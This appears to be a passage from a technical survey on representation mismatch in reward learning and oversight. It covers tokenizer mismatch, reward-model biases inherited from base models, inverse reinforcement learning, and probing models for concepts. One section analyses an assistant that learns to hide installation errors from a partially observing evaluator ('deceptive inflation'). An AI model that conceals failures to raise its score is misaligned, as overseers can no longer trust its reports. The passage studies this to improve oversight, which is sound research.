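Tejaswi and colleagues use a diffusion model, LLaDA, with a different vocabulary from their reward models. About 45% of LLaDA's tokens have no match in the Llama-based reward model and 55% have none in the Qwen-based one, so E_k doesn't exist for those tokens. The researchers set it to zero, which means only matched tokens contribute to the gradient. If the text already contains an unmatched token, the reward model receives a list of zeros in its place.

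The unmatched tokens can still move, because the method updates the raw scores that feed the diffusion model's softmax. Let g_k be the rate at which the reward rises with q_k, and let ḡ be the average of g_k weighted by the probabilities. The derivative of the reward with respect to the raw score of token k is

q_k · (g_k − ḡ).

For an unmatched token, g_k = 0. Suppose "good" has a probability of 0.3 and g = 1, "bad" has 0.1 and g = −1, and the unmatched "excellent" has 0.6. Then ḡ = 0.2, and the derivatives with respect to the raw scores are 0.24, −0.12 and −0.12. The reward model provides no information about "excellent", yet the update lowers its raw score as much as that of "bad". The effect on unmatched tokens reverses when the matched tokens are harmful on average, whereas GOLD's distillation loss always pushes in one direction.

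In practice, guidance still helped. Tejaswi and colleagues generated four answers to each prompt and recorded the best score. With the Llama-based reward model, the best score averaged 6.40 on one benchmark with guidance and 5.34 without it. With the Qwen-based model, it averaged 2.80 with guidance and 1.77 without it. But the same reward model both guided and scored the answers, so some of the gain may come from exploiting that model's quirks. Compared with a standard method, training on guided answers improved the reward by up to 0.52 for LLaDA and by up to 0.90 for Dream, a diffusion model whose vocabulary matches the reward model's. Dream and LLaDA differ in other ways, so the mismatch may not explain LLaDA's smaller gain. Tejaswi and colleagues list a more principled treatment of mismatched tokenizers as future work.

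### When the policy's own text is re-encoded

A mismatch can arise even if the policy is the only model involved. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has a single token for "The", but it also has tokens for "T" and "he". The tokenizer always encodes the word as "The", whereas the policy generates one token at a time and sometimes produces "T" and then "he". If the system stores only the text and encodes it again for training, the text and its reward stay the same, but the update raises or lowers the probability of "The" instead of the tokens the policy generated.

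Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much this matters. They trained models on problems with checkable answers and ran the test in the opposite direction, splitting tokens that the policy had written whole, because this let them control how many tokens changed. From one set of weights they computed an update on a batch of eight answers, then started again from the same weights and computed an update on the same answers with some tokens split. The prompts, text, rewards and advantages were identical. For two updates u and v, they measured the distance

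c = ‖u − v‖ / [½(‖u‖ + ‖v‖)].

To judge whether a value of c is large, they also computed an update on eight different answers from the same task. The ratio R is the average distance caused by splitting divided by the average distance caused by changing the batch, so R = 1 means splitting tokens changes the update as much, on average, as replacing the whole batch.

For Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition, splitting one random token per answer, or about one in 25, gave R = 0.556. The split changed the update more than half as much as a new batch did, although the text stayed the same. The next table gives R for other choices. Its last column uses the plain gradient instead of the full update because the optimiser, AdamW, can exaggerate small changes.

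| Tokens split | R, full update | R, gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, at random | 0.475 | 0.344 |
| One per answer, as late as possible | 0.433 | 0.268 |
| One per answer, at random | 0.556 | 0.426 |
| One per answer, as early as possible | 0.715 | 0.614 |
| 33%, at random | 0.945 | 0.972 |

R rose with the share of split tokens in all four models Dong and Qin tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters. Training all the weights instead of a low-rank add-on lowered the average from 0.764 to 0.511. Early splits mattered more than late ones, but the tokens that were split early also differed from those split late, so position may not fully explain the difference.

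If these changes pointed in random directions, they would largely cancel over many batches. Dong and Qin measured the overlap between changes from different batches with a statistic that is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. It was 0.145 when a third of the tokens were split and 0.160 when only the earliest token was split, compared with about 0.01 for changes caused by replacing the batch. At 0.160, the shared part of the combined change is larger than the random part after about seven batches. This calculation assumes the weights stay fixed, and Dong and Qin did not test whether the shared direction persists as training changes them.

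### Why reweighting cannot repair the update

Training methods often correct for mismatches by weighting some tokens or answers more than others. Dong and Qin tried five training objectives with different weightings, and a substantial change in the update remained with each one. They also prove, for a simple model, that no weighting can remove this change.

Suppose the only possible texts are aa, ab, ba and bb. One policy has a token for each text and stores four raw scores in a single table. The other writes one letter at a time and has one table for the first letter, another for the letter after a, and a third for the letter after b. Each text has the same probability under both policies. Both now produce ab and receive a reward for it.

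A gradient step with weight λ raises the raw score of the chosen token by λ(1 − π), where π is its probability, and lowers the score of every other token in the same table by λ times that token's probability. The whole-text policy keeps all four texts in one table, so the step changes the balance between ba and bb even though neither appeared:

change in log [π(ba) / π(bb)] = λ · [π(bb) − π(ba)].

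If ba has a probability of 0.4 and bb has 0.2, a step with λ = 1 reduces the ratio of ba to bb from 2 to 2 · e^(−0.2), or about 1.64. The letter-by-letter policy used only its tables for the first letter and for the letter after a. Its ratio of ba to bb depends on the table for the letter after b, so it stays at exactly 2 whatever weights the step uses.

The two policies can therefore agree after the step only if λ = 0, which leaves the whole-text policy unchanged. The letter-by-letter policy must then stay unchanged too, so its weights must also be zero. Length corrections, probability ratios and clipping all work by choosing these weights, so none of them can make the policies agree after a step that changes them. The only exception is when ba and bb are equally likely, since the ratio then stays the same in both policies. A real network doesn't have separate tables, because all its predictions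 share the same parameters, so the evidence for networks is the experiment with five objectives.

### How often it happens and how to avoid it

Dong and Qin then checked how often decoding and re-encoding would change an answer's tokens in a real training system. They sampled 2,048 answers from each of four models in three settings, decoded them and encoded them again. Changes were most common for Qwen2.5-0.5B, affecting 4.1% of its answers to GSM8K problems, or 5.2% when the prompts used a chat format. In every other setting, at most 0.39% of answers were affected. The affected answers differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, so the changes never reached more than 0.08% of all tokens. The experiments split at least 3% of tokens, almost 40 times as much. Most of the natural changes merged tokens, whereas the experiments split them.

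To see whether the changes affect what a model learns, Dong and Qin ran 18 pairs of training runs on GSM8K. Both runs in a pair used the same fixed answers, but one had a tenth of its tokens split. The run with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. A result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The original-token run's average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true average could be zero. The preregistered analysis dropped two pairs in which that run had scored below 10%, which raised its lead to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. But removing that run's worst results favours it, and Dong and Qin rightly emphasise the figure for all 18 pairs. Final accuracy is also very noisy. The gap between runs that differed only in the order of their data had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

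These results suggest that re-encoding does little harm in ordinary single-answer training, where it affects far fewer tokens than the experiment did. The harm is less certain for agents that use tools. Their systems repeatedly reassemble a conversation from the model's words and the tools' output, and in the cases that Dong and Qin constructed, this usually changed the text as well as the tokens. Dong and Qin's measurements don't cover such changes.

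The remedy is to keep the numerical IDs of the tokens the policy chose and train on exactly those. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sends these IDs over a network, all the way from the server that runs the agents to the program that trains them. Sending only text would force the trainer to encode it again. Agents can take dozens of turns and produce tens of thousands of tokens, so there would be many opportunities for error.

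Token IDs have meaning only within one vocabulary, so a reward model with a different tokenizer needs the text, as does a second policy that learns from the first one's answers. A system can keep both the text and the IDs, using the text to compute the reward and the IDs to compute the update. Token-level rewards computed with a different tokenizer would still require one of the sharing rules above.

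### The same preferences on different base models

Passing text correctly between models doesn't remove every difference in representation. Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on people's preferences, and the reward model inherits that language model's associations between words.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in ten public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's about 128,000. Two of the models were trained by the same developer on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love"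 and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

The study also found that some reward models gave the names of minority groups very low scores, in one case alongside words such as "killers" and "massacres". Christian and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training the models to penalise harmful text. If hateful replies often mention a group, a model can learn to penalise the group's name as well as the hatred itself.

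A single question is a narrow test, so a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the same ten models on 54 versions of it, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The models scored words from a psychological list that distinguishes agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", from communion words, such as "love" and "friends". For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for negative questions, so the models were not simply favouring certain words whatever the question. The differences were of medium size, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words in Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion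 words and 2.3 agency words in Llama-based models.

The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that the underlying Gemma and Llama models gave to these words, both before and after their training as chat assistants. This analysis used only nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies, so the way the tokenizers split words can't explain the pattern.

Christian and colleagues also compared the language models as if one were the result of training the other on a reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally turns a model π₁ into a model π₂ whose probabilities are proportional to π₁(y) · exp(βr(y)), where r is the reward and β sets its strength. Solving for r gives

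r(y) = [log π₂(y) − log π₁(y)] / β + a constant.

The difference between two language models' log-probabilities defines a reward that would turn one model into the other. Christian and colleagues weighted this difference by the models' average probability for each token, so that tokens neither model would use don't dominate. "Freedom" had the highest weighted value of any token for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

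To rule out differences in preference data, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. On subsets of another collection, more data reduced the gap, but largely removing it took around 100,000 preferences or more. A Qwen-based reward model still differed from the other two after 100,000 preferences. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences also kept a large gap, although their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may preserve its values too.

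The preference data probably don't rule out these differences, just as the comparisons of clean and dirty floors didn't determine the value of the vase. People who compare two replies to a coding question or a request for advice reveal little about whether they value love above freedom, so part of each reward model's score probably comes from what its base model learned from other text. That part is a spurious signal because it reflects how the overseer was built, not what the labellers preferred.

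Christian and colleagues infer from the highest-scoring words that a policy trained on such a reward model would acquire its leanings. A developer would not learn this from ordinary benchmarks. Nine of the ten reward models, including both Gemma-based and Llama-based ones, ranked in the top 20 on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two replies higher.

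## Learning goals from people who describe the task with different features

Robot designers have often chosen a list of features by hand instead of building a reward model on a language model. The robot then only has to learn how much each feature matters, which it can do from a few examples. But the person who supplies the examples may care about something that isn't on the list.

Reward learning means inferring what a person values from evidence such as a demonstration of the task, a correction (pushing the robot's arm away from a vase, say) or a comparison of two attempts. The robot usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

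r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …,

and looks for the weights that make the person's behaviour most probable. It then plans its own actions to maximise the learned reward. In their 2024 review of robot learning, Bobu and colleagues contrast this with imitation, which copies a person's actions along with their mistakes and copes badly with new surroundings. A reward captures why the person acted as they did, so it can guide the robot in a kitchen it has never seen, provided that the features include the person's reasons.

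### When the robot lacks a feature

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a kitchen. Its owner dislikes detours, at a cost of 1 per extra metre, and dislikes coffee passing over a laptop much more, at a cost of 10. Write x for the extra metres, and let z be 1 if the path crosses the laptop and 0 if it doesn't. The owner's reward is

r = −x − 10z.

The robot's only feature is x, the number of extra metres in a route. While the owner is teaching it, the laptop lies on the direct route, which therefore has a reward of −10. A detour that adds two metres avoids the laptop and has a reward of −2. The owner rates the detour 8 points higher, and the only difference the robot can represent is the two extra metres. It therefore learns a weight of +4 for each extra metre, although the owner's true weight is −1.

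In general, let the true reward be ax + bz, with x and z measured from their averages, and let the robot fit wx to the person's ratings by least squares. Setting the derivative of E[(ax + bz − wx)²] to zero gives

w = a + b · E[xz] / E[x²].

The fraction is the average change in z when x rises by 1. In the kitchen it is −½, so w = −1 + (−10)(−½) = 4. The missing feature's weight has shifted to x, which correlates with it.

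The mistake does no harm while the laptop stays where it is, because the robot takes the detour its owner wants. Once the owner puts the laptop away, the direct route is best, but the robot looks for the longest path available. A ten-metre detour reduces the owner's reward by 10 but increases the learned reward by 40.

More ratings from the same kitchen wouldn't correct the weight, but more varied lessons would. If the laptop lies on the direct route in half the lessons and on the detour in the rest, x and z are uncorrelated and the robot learns the correct weight of −1. This removes the misplaced signal, but the robot still can't distinguish routes that pass over the laptop from routes that don't. It now prefers the direct route and carries coffee over the laptop whenever the laptop is there.

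### When the person has a simpler view of the problem

The person can also be the one missing a distinction. Someone who stands in a bike lane may not have noticed it, but an observer who assumes they have could conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain construals, which are simplified views of a problem made up of the concepts a person is using and what they take to follow from them. People simplify because planning with every detail takes effort.

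Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer a reward from demonstrations, assumes that the person plans with the true rules of the task, T, which determine where each action leads. For a reward R and an observed path, it computes

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R, T) · P(R).

Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward together with the rules the person has in mind, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

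In their illustration, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know that the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant.

Suppose an observer gives even odds to either shop being her favourite and, independently, to her knowing about the building. Suppose also that she always goes to her favourite among the shops she thinks she can reach. After she goes to the restaurant, the standard method gives a probability of zero that she prefers the bakery, because it assumes that if she did, she would have walked through the building. Under joint inference, three of the four equally likely combinations of preference and knowledge fit her path. She prefers the bakery in one of them, so the probability is one third. If the observer then learns that she doesn't know about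 the building, the probability returns to one half, because she would have gone to the restaurant whichever shop she preferred.

Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walkers in simple mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The obstacles were blue blocks of three by three squares, some with a light blue "notch" that walkers could pass through. The walkers differed in which goal they preferred and whether they understood notches, which gave four combinations, and each walker crossed three mazes. One walker preferred pink but took notches for solid wall, and could reach the pink goal in only one maze. From its three paths, the standard method inferred with confidence that yellow was worth more, while joint inference correctly chose pink. When the walker understood notches, joint inference did about as well as the standard method.

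The paper also gives an upper limit on how much performance can differ between a learner that models the construal and one that doesn't:

gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · D.

Here γ is the discount on future rewards, R_max is the size of the largest reward, and D measures the largest difference between T and T̃. The limit grows quickly as γ approaches 1, but it doesn't show that a gap of that size occurs. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, an open passage that the person believes is closed gives D = 2 and a limit of 180. But total discounted reward can only range from −10 to 10 here, so the gap can't exceed 20. The mazes are therefore better evidence of the problem than the formula.

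Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about notches and preferred pink. In the difficult case, 70% correctly answered that the walker preferred pink, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Across the four cases, people's average preference judgments correlated at 0.970 with joint inference and 0.757 with the standard method. Four data points are too few to show much about the size of that difference, but the standard method clearly failed on a case that most people got right.

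The instructions helped participants by warning them that a walker might not be paying attention to the notches, and that a goal might therefore seem inaccessible to the walker. The joint method was also given the two relevant construals and only had to choose between them. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hard-coded list like this would not be enough in the real world, where a person might overlook any of countless features.

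### When the person sees only part of what happens

An evaluator may understand a task perfectly and still lack the evidence to judge it, like the overseer who couldn't see the vase. Lang and colleagues give an example with their software-installing assistant. The assistant first installs a driver, for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install a second program, CUDA, which adds 10 to the reward if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts a further r because the user dislikes it.

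The evaluator sees only a log. If the log confirms only the driver, the assistant either stopped (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −4 − r). An evaluator who assigns probability h to a hidden failure scores this log at 1 − h(5 + r). An openly reported failure scores −4, so hiding it scores higher whenever h is less than 5/(5 + r), which is about 83% when r = 1. The table gives the average value of each policy for two evaluators, again with r = 1.

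| CUDA succeeds | Evaluator's suspicion h | Policy | True value | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| 50% | 50% | Try, report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Try, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −4.4 |
| 10% | 90% | Try, report errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Try, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The first evaluator's feedback selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. The second evaluator is suspicious enough that hiding errors no longer benefits the assistant. The assistant should now stop after installing the driver, because the CUDA installation will probably fail. But stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, so the assistant makes the worse choice of attempting the installation just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

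Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification". For each sequence of events, they define the underestimation error as the amount by which the true value exceeds the evaluator's score, or zero if it doesn't. A policy overjustifies if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the best policy's. In the second case, the best policy has an underestimation error of 5.4 and the trained one has none. A PhD student does something similar by spending the whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

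They prove that these are the only two ways to fail in their setting. Suppose each situation always produces the same observation, and training finds a policy that maximises the evaluator's score but not the true value. If the policy with the highest true value does not also maximise the score, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Making evaluators more suspicious can therefore replace one failure with the other.

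### When the true reward can still be recovered

The learner in these examples treats the evaluator's score as the true value. It could do better if it knew what the evaluator believes after each observation. These beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each possible sequence of events, and G is the list of the sequences' true values. From unlimited comparisons, the learner can recover the evaluator's scores, BG, up to a constant. A list that differs from G by G′ produces the same feedback if BG′ = 0. Lang and colleagues show that the comparisons determine G, up to a constant, exactly when no nonzero G′ with BG′ = 0 can come from summing rewards for individual states.

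That last condition can let the learner work out the value of outcomes the evaluator can't see, because it links them to outcomes the evaluator can see. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, an add-on that leaves no message in the log when it succeeds. If the log shows only Python, the assistant may have installed NumPy or never tried, but the evaluator always sees failures. If doing nothing has a value of 0, a failed NumPy installation without Python has a value of −1, and Python followed by the same failure has a value of 0, then Python alone must be worth 1. If the evaluator gives silent success a probability of 0.9 and scores the ambiguous log at 5.5, the value v of installing both satisfies 0.1 · 1 + 0.9v = 5.5, which gives v = 6.

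No such calculation works for CUDA. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average of the two values. A learner could therefore give an arbitrarily high value to success with errors suppressed and a correspondingly low value to ordinary success. In experiments with a simulated evaluator, naive training chose the wrong policy in all four settings, while a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs chose the right one in all but the first case in the table. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second case to luck, because the feedback did not determine the reward there either.

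People can't realistically hold beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a complicated task, so Lang and Forré assume that they think in terms of features. Each outcome has a list of true feature strengths, λ, and an evaluator who sees it forms a list of believed strengths, ε. If R is the list of weights the evaluator puts on the features, the outcome's true value is λ · R and the evaluator's score is ε · R. A learner that knows both λ and ε for each outcome can recover the true values if every λ is a weighted sum of the ε's that the evaluator's observations produce.

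Their example concerns code with four features: a security flaw, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator believes that four pieces of code have the strengths

(0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 3, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 1).

The fourth piece does contain a security flaw, but the evaluator missed it. Every list therefore begins with 0, and the scores are compatible with any weight for security flaws, even a positive one. If we add a fifth piece of code in which the evaluator notices a security flaw, so that its list is (1, 0, 0, 1), the scores determine all four weights, although the evaluator still misjudges the fourth piece.

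Suppose the fourth piece scores 2 and the fifth scores −3. The learner infers that validity is worth 2 and a security flaw is worth −5, so it can correct the fourth score to −3. If it had assumed that the evaluator noticed both flaws, it would have had two identical feature lists with different scores, and a least-squares fit would have averaged the scores and given a flaw a weight of −2.5.

All of this requires knowing what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the feedback determines the reward, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Lang and Forré also show that the learner can use a longer list of features instead of the person's exact ones, if one linear map can turn it into both the true and the believed strengths of the person's features. But extra features can add to what the feedback leaves undetermined, so a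 longer list may require feedback on more varied observations. Lang and Forré suggest taking such a list from a large pretrained model but don't test the idea.

### What a mismatch costs in teaching

Teaching experiments can separate the effects of mismatched representations from those of the teacher's errors. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave a teacher and a student the same items arranged on a grid. The teacher knew the category of every item and revealed one example of each category, and the student had to work out the rest. The researchers could rearrange the student's grid to make the two representations match less, and corrupt the teacher's labels to make the teacher less accurate.

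A smaller case shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose the teacher sees six items in the order A B C D E F, where the first three are red and the others blue. The teacher reveals that B is red and E is blue, expecting the student to give every other item the colour of the nearest example. In the teacher's order, this rule gets every item right. But the student sees the order A B D C E F, so the same rule makes D red and C blue, even though both of the teacher's labels were correct. A teacher who knew the student's order could have revealed B and D instead, leaving only C wrong.

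In simulations, students could do better with a closely matched teacher who made mistakes than with a perfectly accurate but poorly matched one. The researchers then had machine teachers choose examples for 480 people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, an error-free teacher with a match of 0.3 led to results similar to those from a teacher with a match of 0.8 and 40% errors. The researchers varied the error rate only in the later analysis, so this doesn't show how people would treat a teacher they had caught making mistakes.

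The pattern was less clear when each category filled a column of the grid. Many participants seemed not to expect columns, and some labelled the items in tile-like patterns instead of using the nearest example. Sharing the arrangement therefore didn't guarantee shared assumptions about how to generalise from it. The match is also harder to achieve for a group. In simulated classes where the teacher knew every student's arrangement and chose the examples that were best on average, accuracy fell quickly as the class grew and then levelled off.

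### Richer models and more feedback

It is tempting to think that a robot could avoid all this by learning its own features from raw camera images, given enough feedback. This can work for a missing feature if the camera records it, but the amount of feedback becomes a problem. Bobu and colleagues measure the alignment of the robot's features φ_R with the person's features φ_H as

−min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · (number of robot features),

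where the sum runs over situations, F is a linear map, and the constant λ sets the size of the penalty. The first term is highest when the robot's features contain everything the person uses, in an easily accessible form. The second penalises extra features, because each is another chance to pick up an accidental correlation. Raw images do well on the first part of this test only if a simple map can find the person's features in them, and badly on the second.

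*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that such correlations can seriously impair learning. In its simulations of a robot arm, 2,037 numbers described each movement, while the simulated person cared about only four features. Networks that learned their features from preferences often did worse on new preferences than networks with random features. The researchers instead asked which two of three movements were most similar, and trained the network to place those two close together. With 1,000 such questions, this method beat every other one they tried, but with 100 it was no better than random features. In a study with ten people and only two features, it halved the error in predicting the features. Some participants found the questions hard when the movements differed in both features.

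In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) learn a person's visual features from their preferences. The person ranks videos three at a time, and the method adjusts an image network so that videos close together in the ranking have similar features. The reward is how closely the robot's behaviour matches a video of good behaviour in those features. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings from a simulated person, the robot succeeded about 70% of the time, as often as when it trained on the true reward. With 25 rankings, it succeeded about 45% of the time.

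Standard reward learning from the same 150 rankings reached about 10% at most, and 300 rankings improved it only slightly. Its network attended to the robot's arm and the background, whereas the new method's network attended to the objects and the goal. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the new method also used ten demonstrations of the task. But other image features, used with the same kind of matching, did no better than about 10%, so demonstrations alone don't explain the gain. Tian and colleagues report needing a fifth as many human rankings on a real robot, where collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

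More feedback can make an observer's inference about a person's goal worse when the two construe the task differently. Suppose an observer assumes that Alice knows about the unlocked building and visits her favourite shop 90% of the time. Each trip to the restaurant multiplies the odds against the bakery by nine, so after three trips they are 729 to 1. If she then finds the courtyard gate open and goes to the bakery, the odds against it fall only to 81 to 1. An observer who knew that she had not known about the building would ignore the first three trips and put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the bakery.

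When an evaluator can't see everything, more comparisons of the same kind won't help, but a new kind of observation can, as the fifth piece of code did. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap evaluations with a few expensive ones in which the evaluator sees everything. They also suggest letting the evaluator question the model about what happened, but this helps only if the model reports what it knows rather than what the evaluator would have concluded anyway.

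## Probing a model for human concepts

An overseer who can't rely on a model's answers can use a probe to look for a chosen concept in the model's activations. The probe's output is in the overseer's terms even if the model encodes the situation differently, so a high score is easy to misread.

### Building a probe

Hex is a board game in which two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied a version of AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and learns by playing against itself. They wanted to know whether it had learned nine concepts familiar to human players. The simplest is the "bridge", two pieces that either of two empty cells would connect, so if the opponent fills one cell, the player can still connect the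 pieces by filling the other.

A probe for the bridge needs labelled examples. Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept. They placed the pattern at various positions on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For boards without the concept, they kept the same kinds of pieces but moved those that formed the pattern to random cells. They then ran every board through the network and recorded h, the activations of one layer. Finally, they fitted a linear classifier, which in its common logistic form estimates the probability of a bridge as

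p = σ(w · h + b).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b but leaves the network unchanged. Accuracy on new boards then indicates how easily the concept can be read from that layer.

Some of this accuracy may not reflect anything the network has learned about Hex, because a probe can learn something from the raw positions of the pieces. To measure this, Lovering and colleagues moved each cell's content to a random new place, using the same rearrangement for every board, kept the labels and trained a second probe. The scrambled boards contain the same information but are meaningless as Hex positions. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's. If the two scored 95% and 70%, for example, selectivity would be 25 percentage points.

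Selectivity was high when using the concept would win the game immediately, and slightly lower when the win was further off. Probes easily detected two concepts that had low selectivity, possibly because they occur along the edges of the board and have few possible arrangements. Judged by accuracy alone, these two would have looked like the network's best-learned concepts.

A network can also encode a concept without using it, so the researchers built 100 boards per concept on which AlphaZero would lose unless it made the right moves. By the end of training, it could use all the concepts that help a player connect pieces. It did less well with "dead cells", which can't affect the outcome whoever fills them. AlphaZero still filled dead cells in about a quarter of the tests, and probes for them were also less accurate. A wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already decided,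 so self-play does little to train the network to tell dead cells from other cells.

### Shuffling the labels

The Hex control scrambles the input, whereas the original control, from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), scrambles the labels. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them.

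| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the neural network could have learned much of the task by itself. The control also changes the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4).

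Later work disputes how to interpret selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a measure that penalises memorisation may favour probes that are too simple to find what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, so subtracting it doesn't correct for the probe alone.

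### Four explanations for a high score

The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes concept mismatch as a basic obstacle to interpreting models, because nothing guarantees that the features and reasoning a model relies on translate well into concepts people can understand. A probe starts from a human concept, so it may miss concepts that people lack. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) describe cases in which an unobserved concept also makes the relationships between known concepts inconsistent with one another until someone adds the missing concept.

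Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not have the concept the probe is named after. The table uses a lie detector as its example.

| What the model encodes | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The concept | Whether it believes its own statement | The score survives the tests below, and changing the feature changes behaviour |
| A correlated concept | Whether it is following instructions | Use examples in which the two concepts disagree |
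| Several narrower concepts | Factual falsehood and flattery, separately | Train on one kind and test on another, or erase one kind and retest |
| Unrelated parts that the probe combines | Features that the model itself never combines | Compare with made-up concepts, and test whether the model uses the combination |

A probe trained to detect truth can do worse than chance when another concept was correlated with truth in its training data. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let c be 1 if the statement follows instructions and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, t and 3c, and that t and c always agree in the training data. Training that penalises large weights gives the two numbers weights in the ratio 1 to 3, because it relies more on the stronger signal, so the probe's score is proportional to t + 9c. The probe classifies the training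 data perfectly, but a true statement that breaks an instruction scores 1 − 9 = −8 and a false one that follows it scores 8, so the probe ranks the false statement higher in every such pair.

The case in the last row of the table can occur even with a linear probe. If a model has one feature for red and another for square, each either 0 or 1, a probe that computes red + square − 1.5 is positive only for red squares, though the model itself may never combine the two features. A probe for an arbitrary pair, such as green triangles, would work equally well, so it is a useful comparison. One can also change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes specifically for red squares. A change in how it treats red things or squares in general would not show that it combines the features.

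### Defining the concept before training

Carefully chosen examples can rule out many correlated concepts from the start. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) call this step delineation and apply it to ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They define each concept by a set of features and take 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each template, one copy of GPT-4o writes a passage with the same structure that contains the concept, and another writes one that doesn't. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something.

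GPT-4o doesn't always follow its instructions when writing examples, so the researchers used a separate prompt to relabel every example. They refined this prompt until it matched human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. They kept only pairs whose two passages received opposite labels, so that sentence structure alone can't reveal the label. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept.

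The researchers trained probes on every layer of seven models with up to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, probes that read the last token detected all four concepts with accuracy well above 50%, except at the embedding layer. This is expected because the embedding layer does not combine the last token with the words before it. The probes remained accurate with fewer than 80 parameters instead of 4,096, which gives them less capacity to learn the concept themselves. The researchers also used random labels and random input text as controls.

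A test of whether a probe can follow a concept through a longer text used 50 generated stories per concept. Each story has 32 sentences, and the concept appears only in the two that link the paragraphs. In a published example, the ambition probe's output rises above 0.5 when the new words imply ambition and falls again afterwards.

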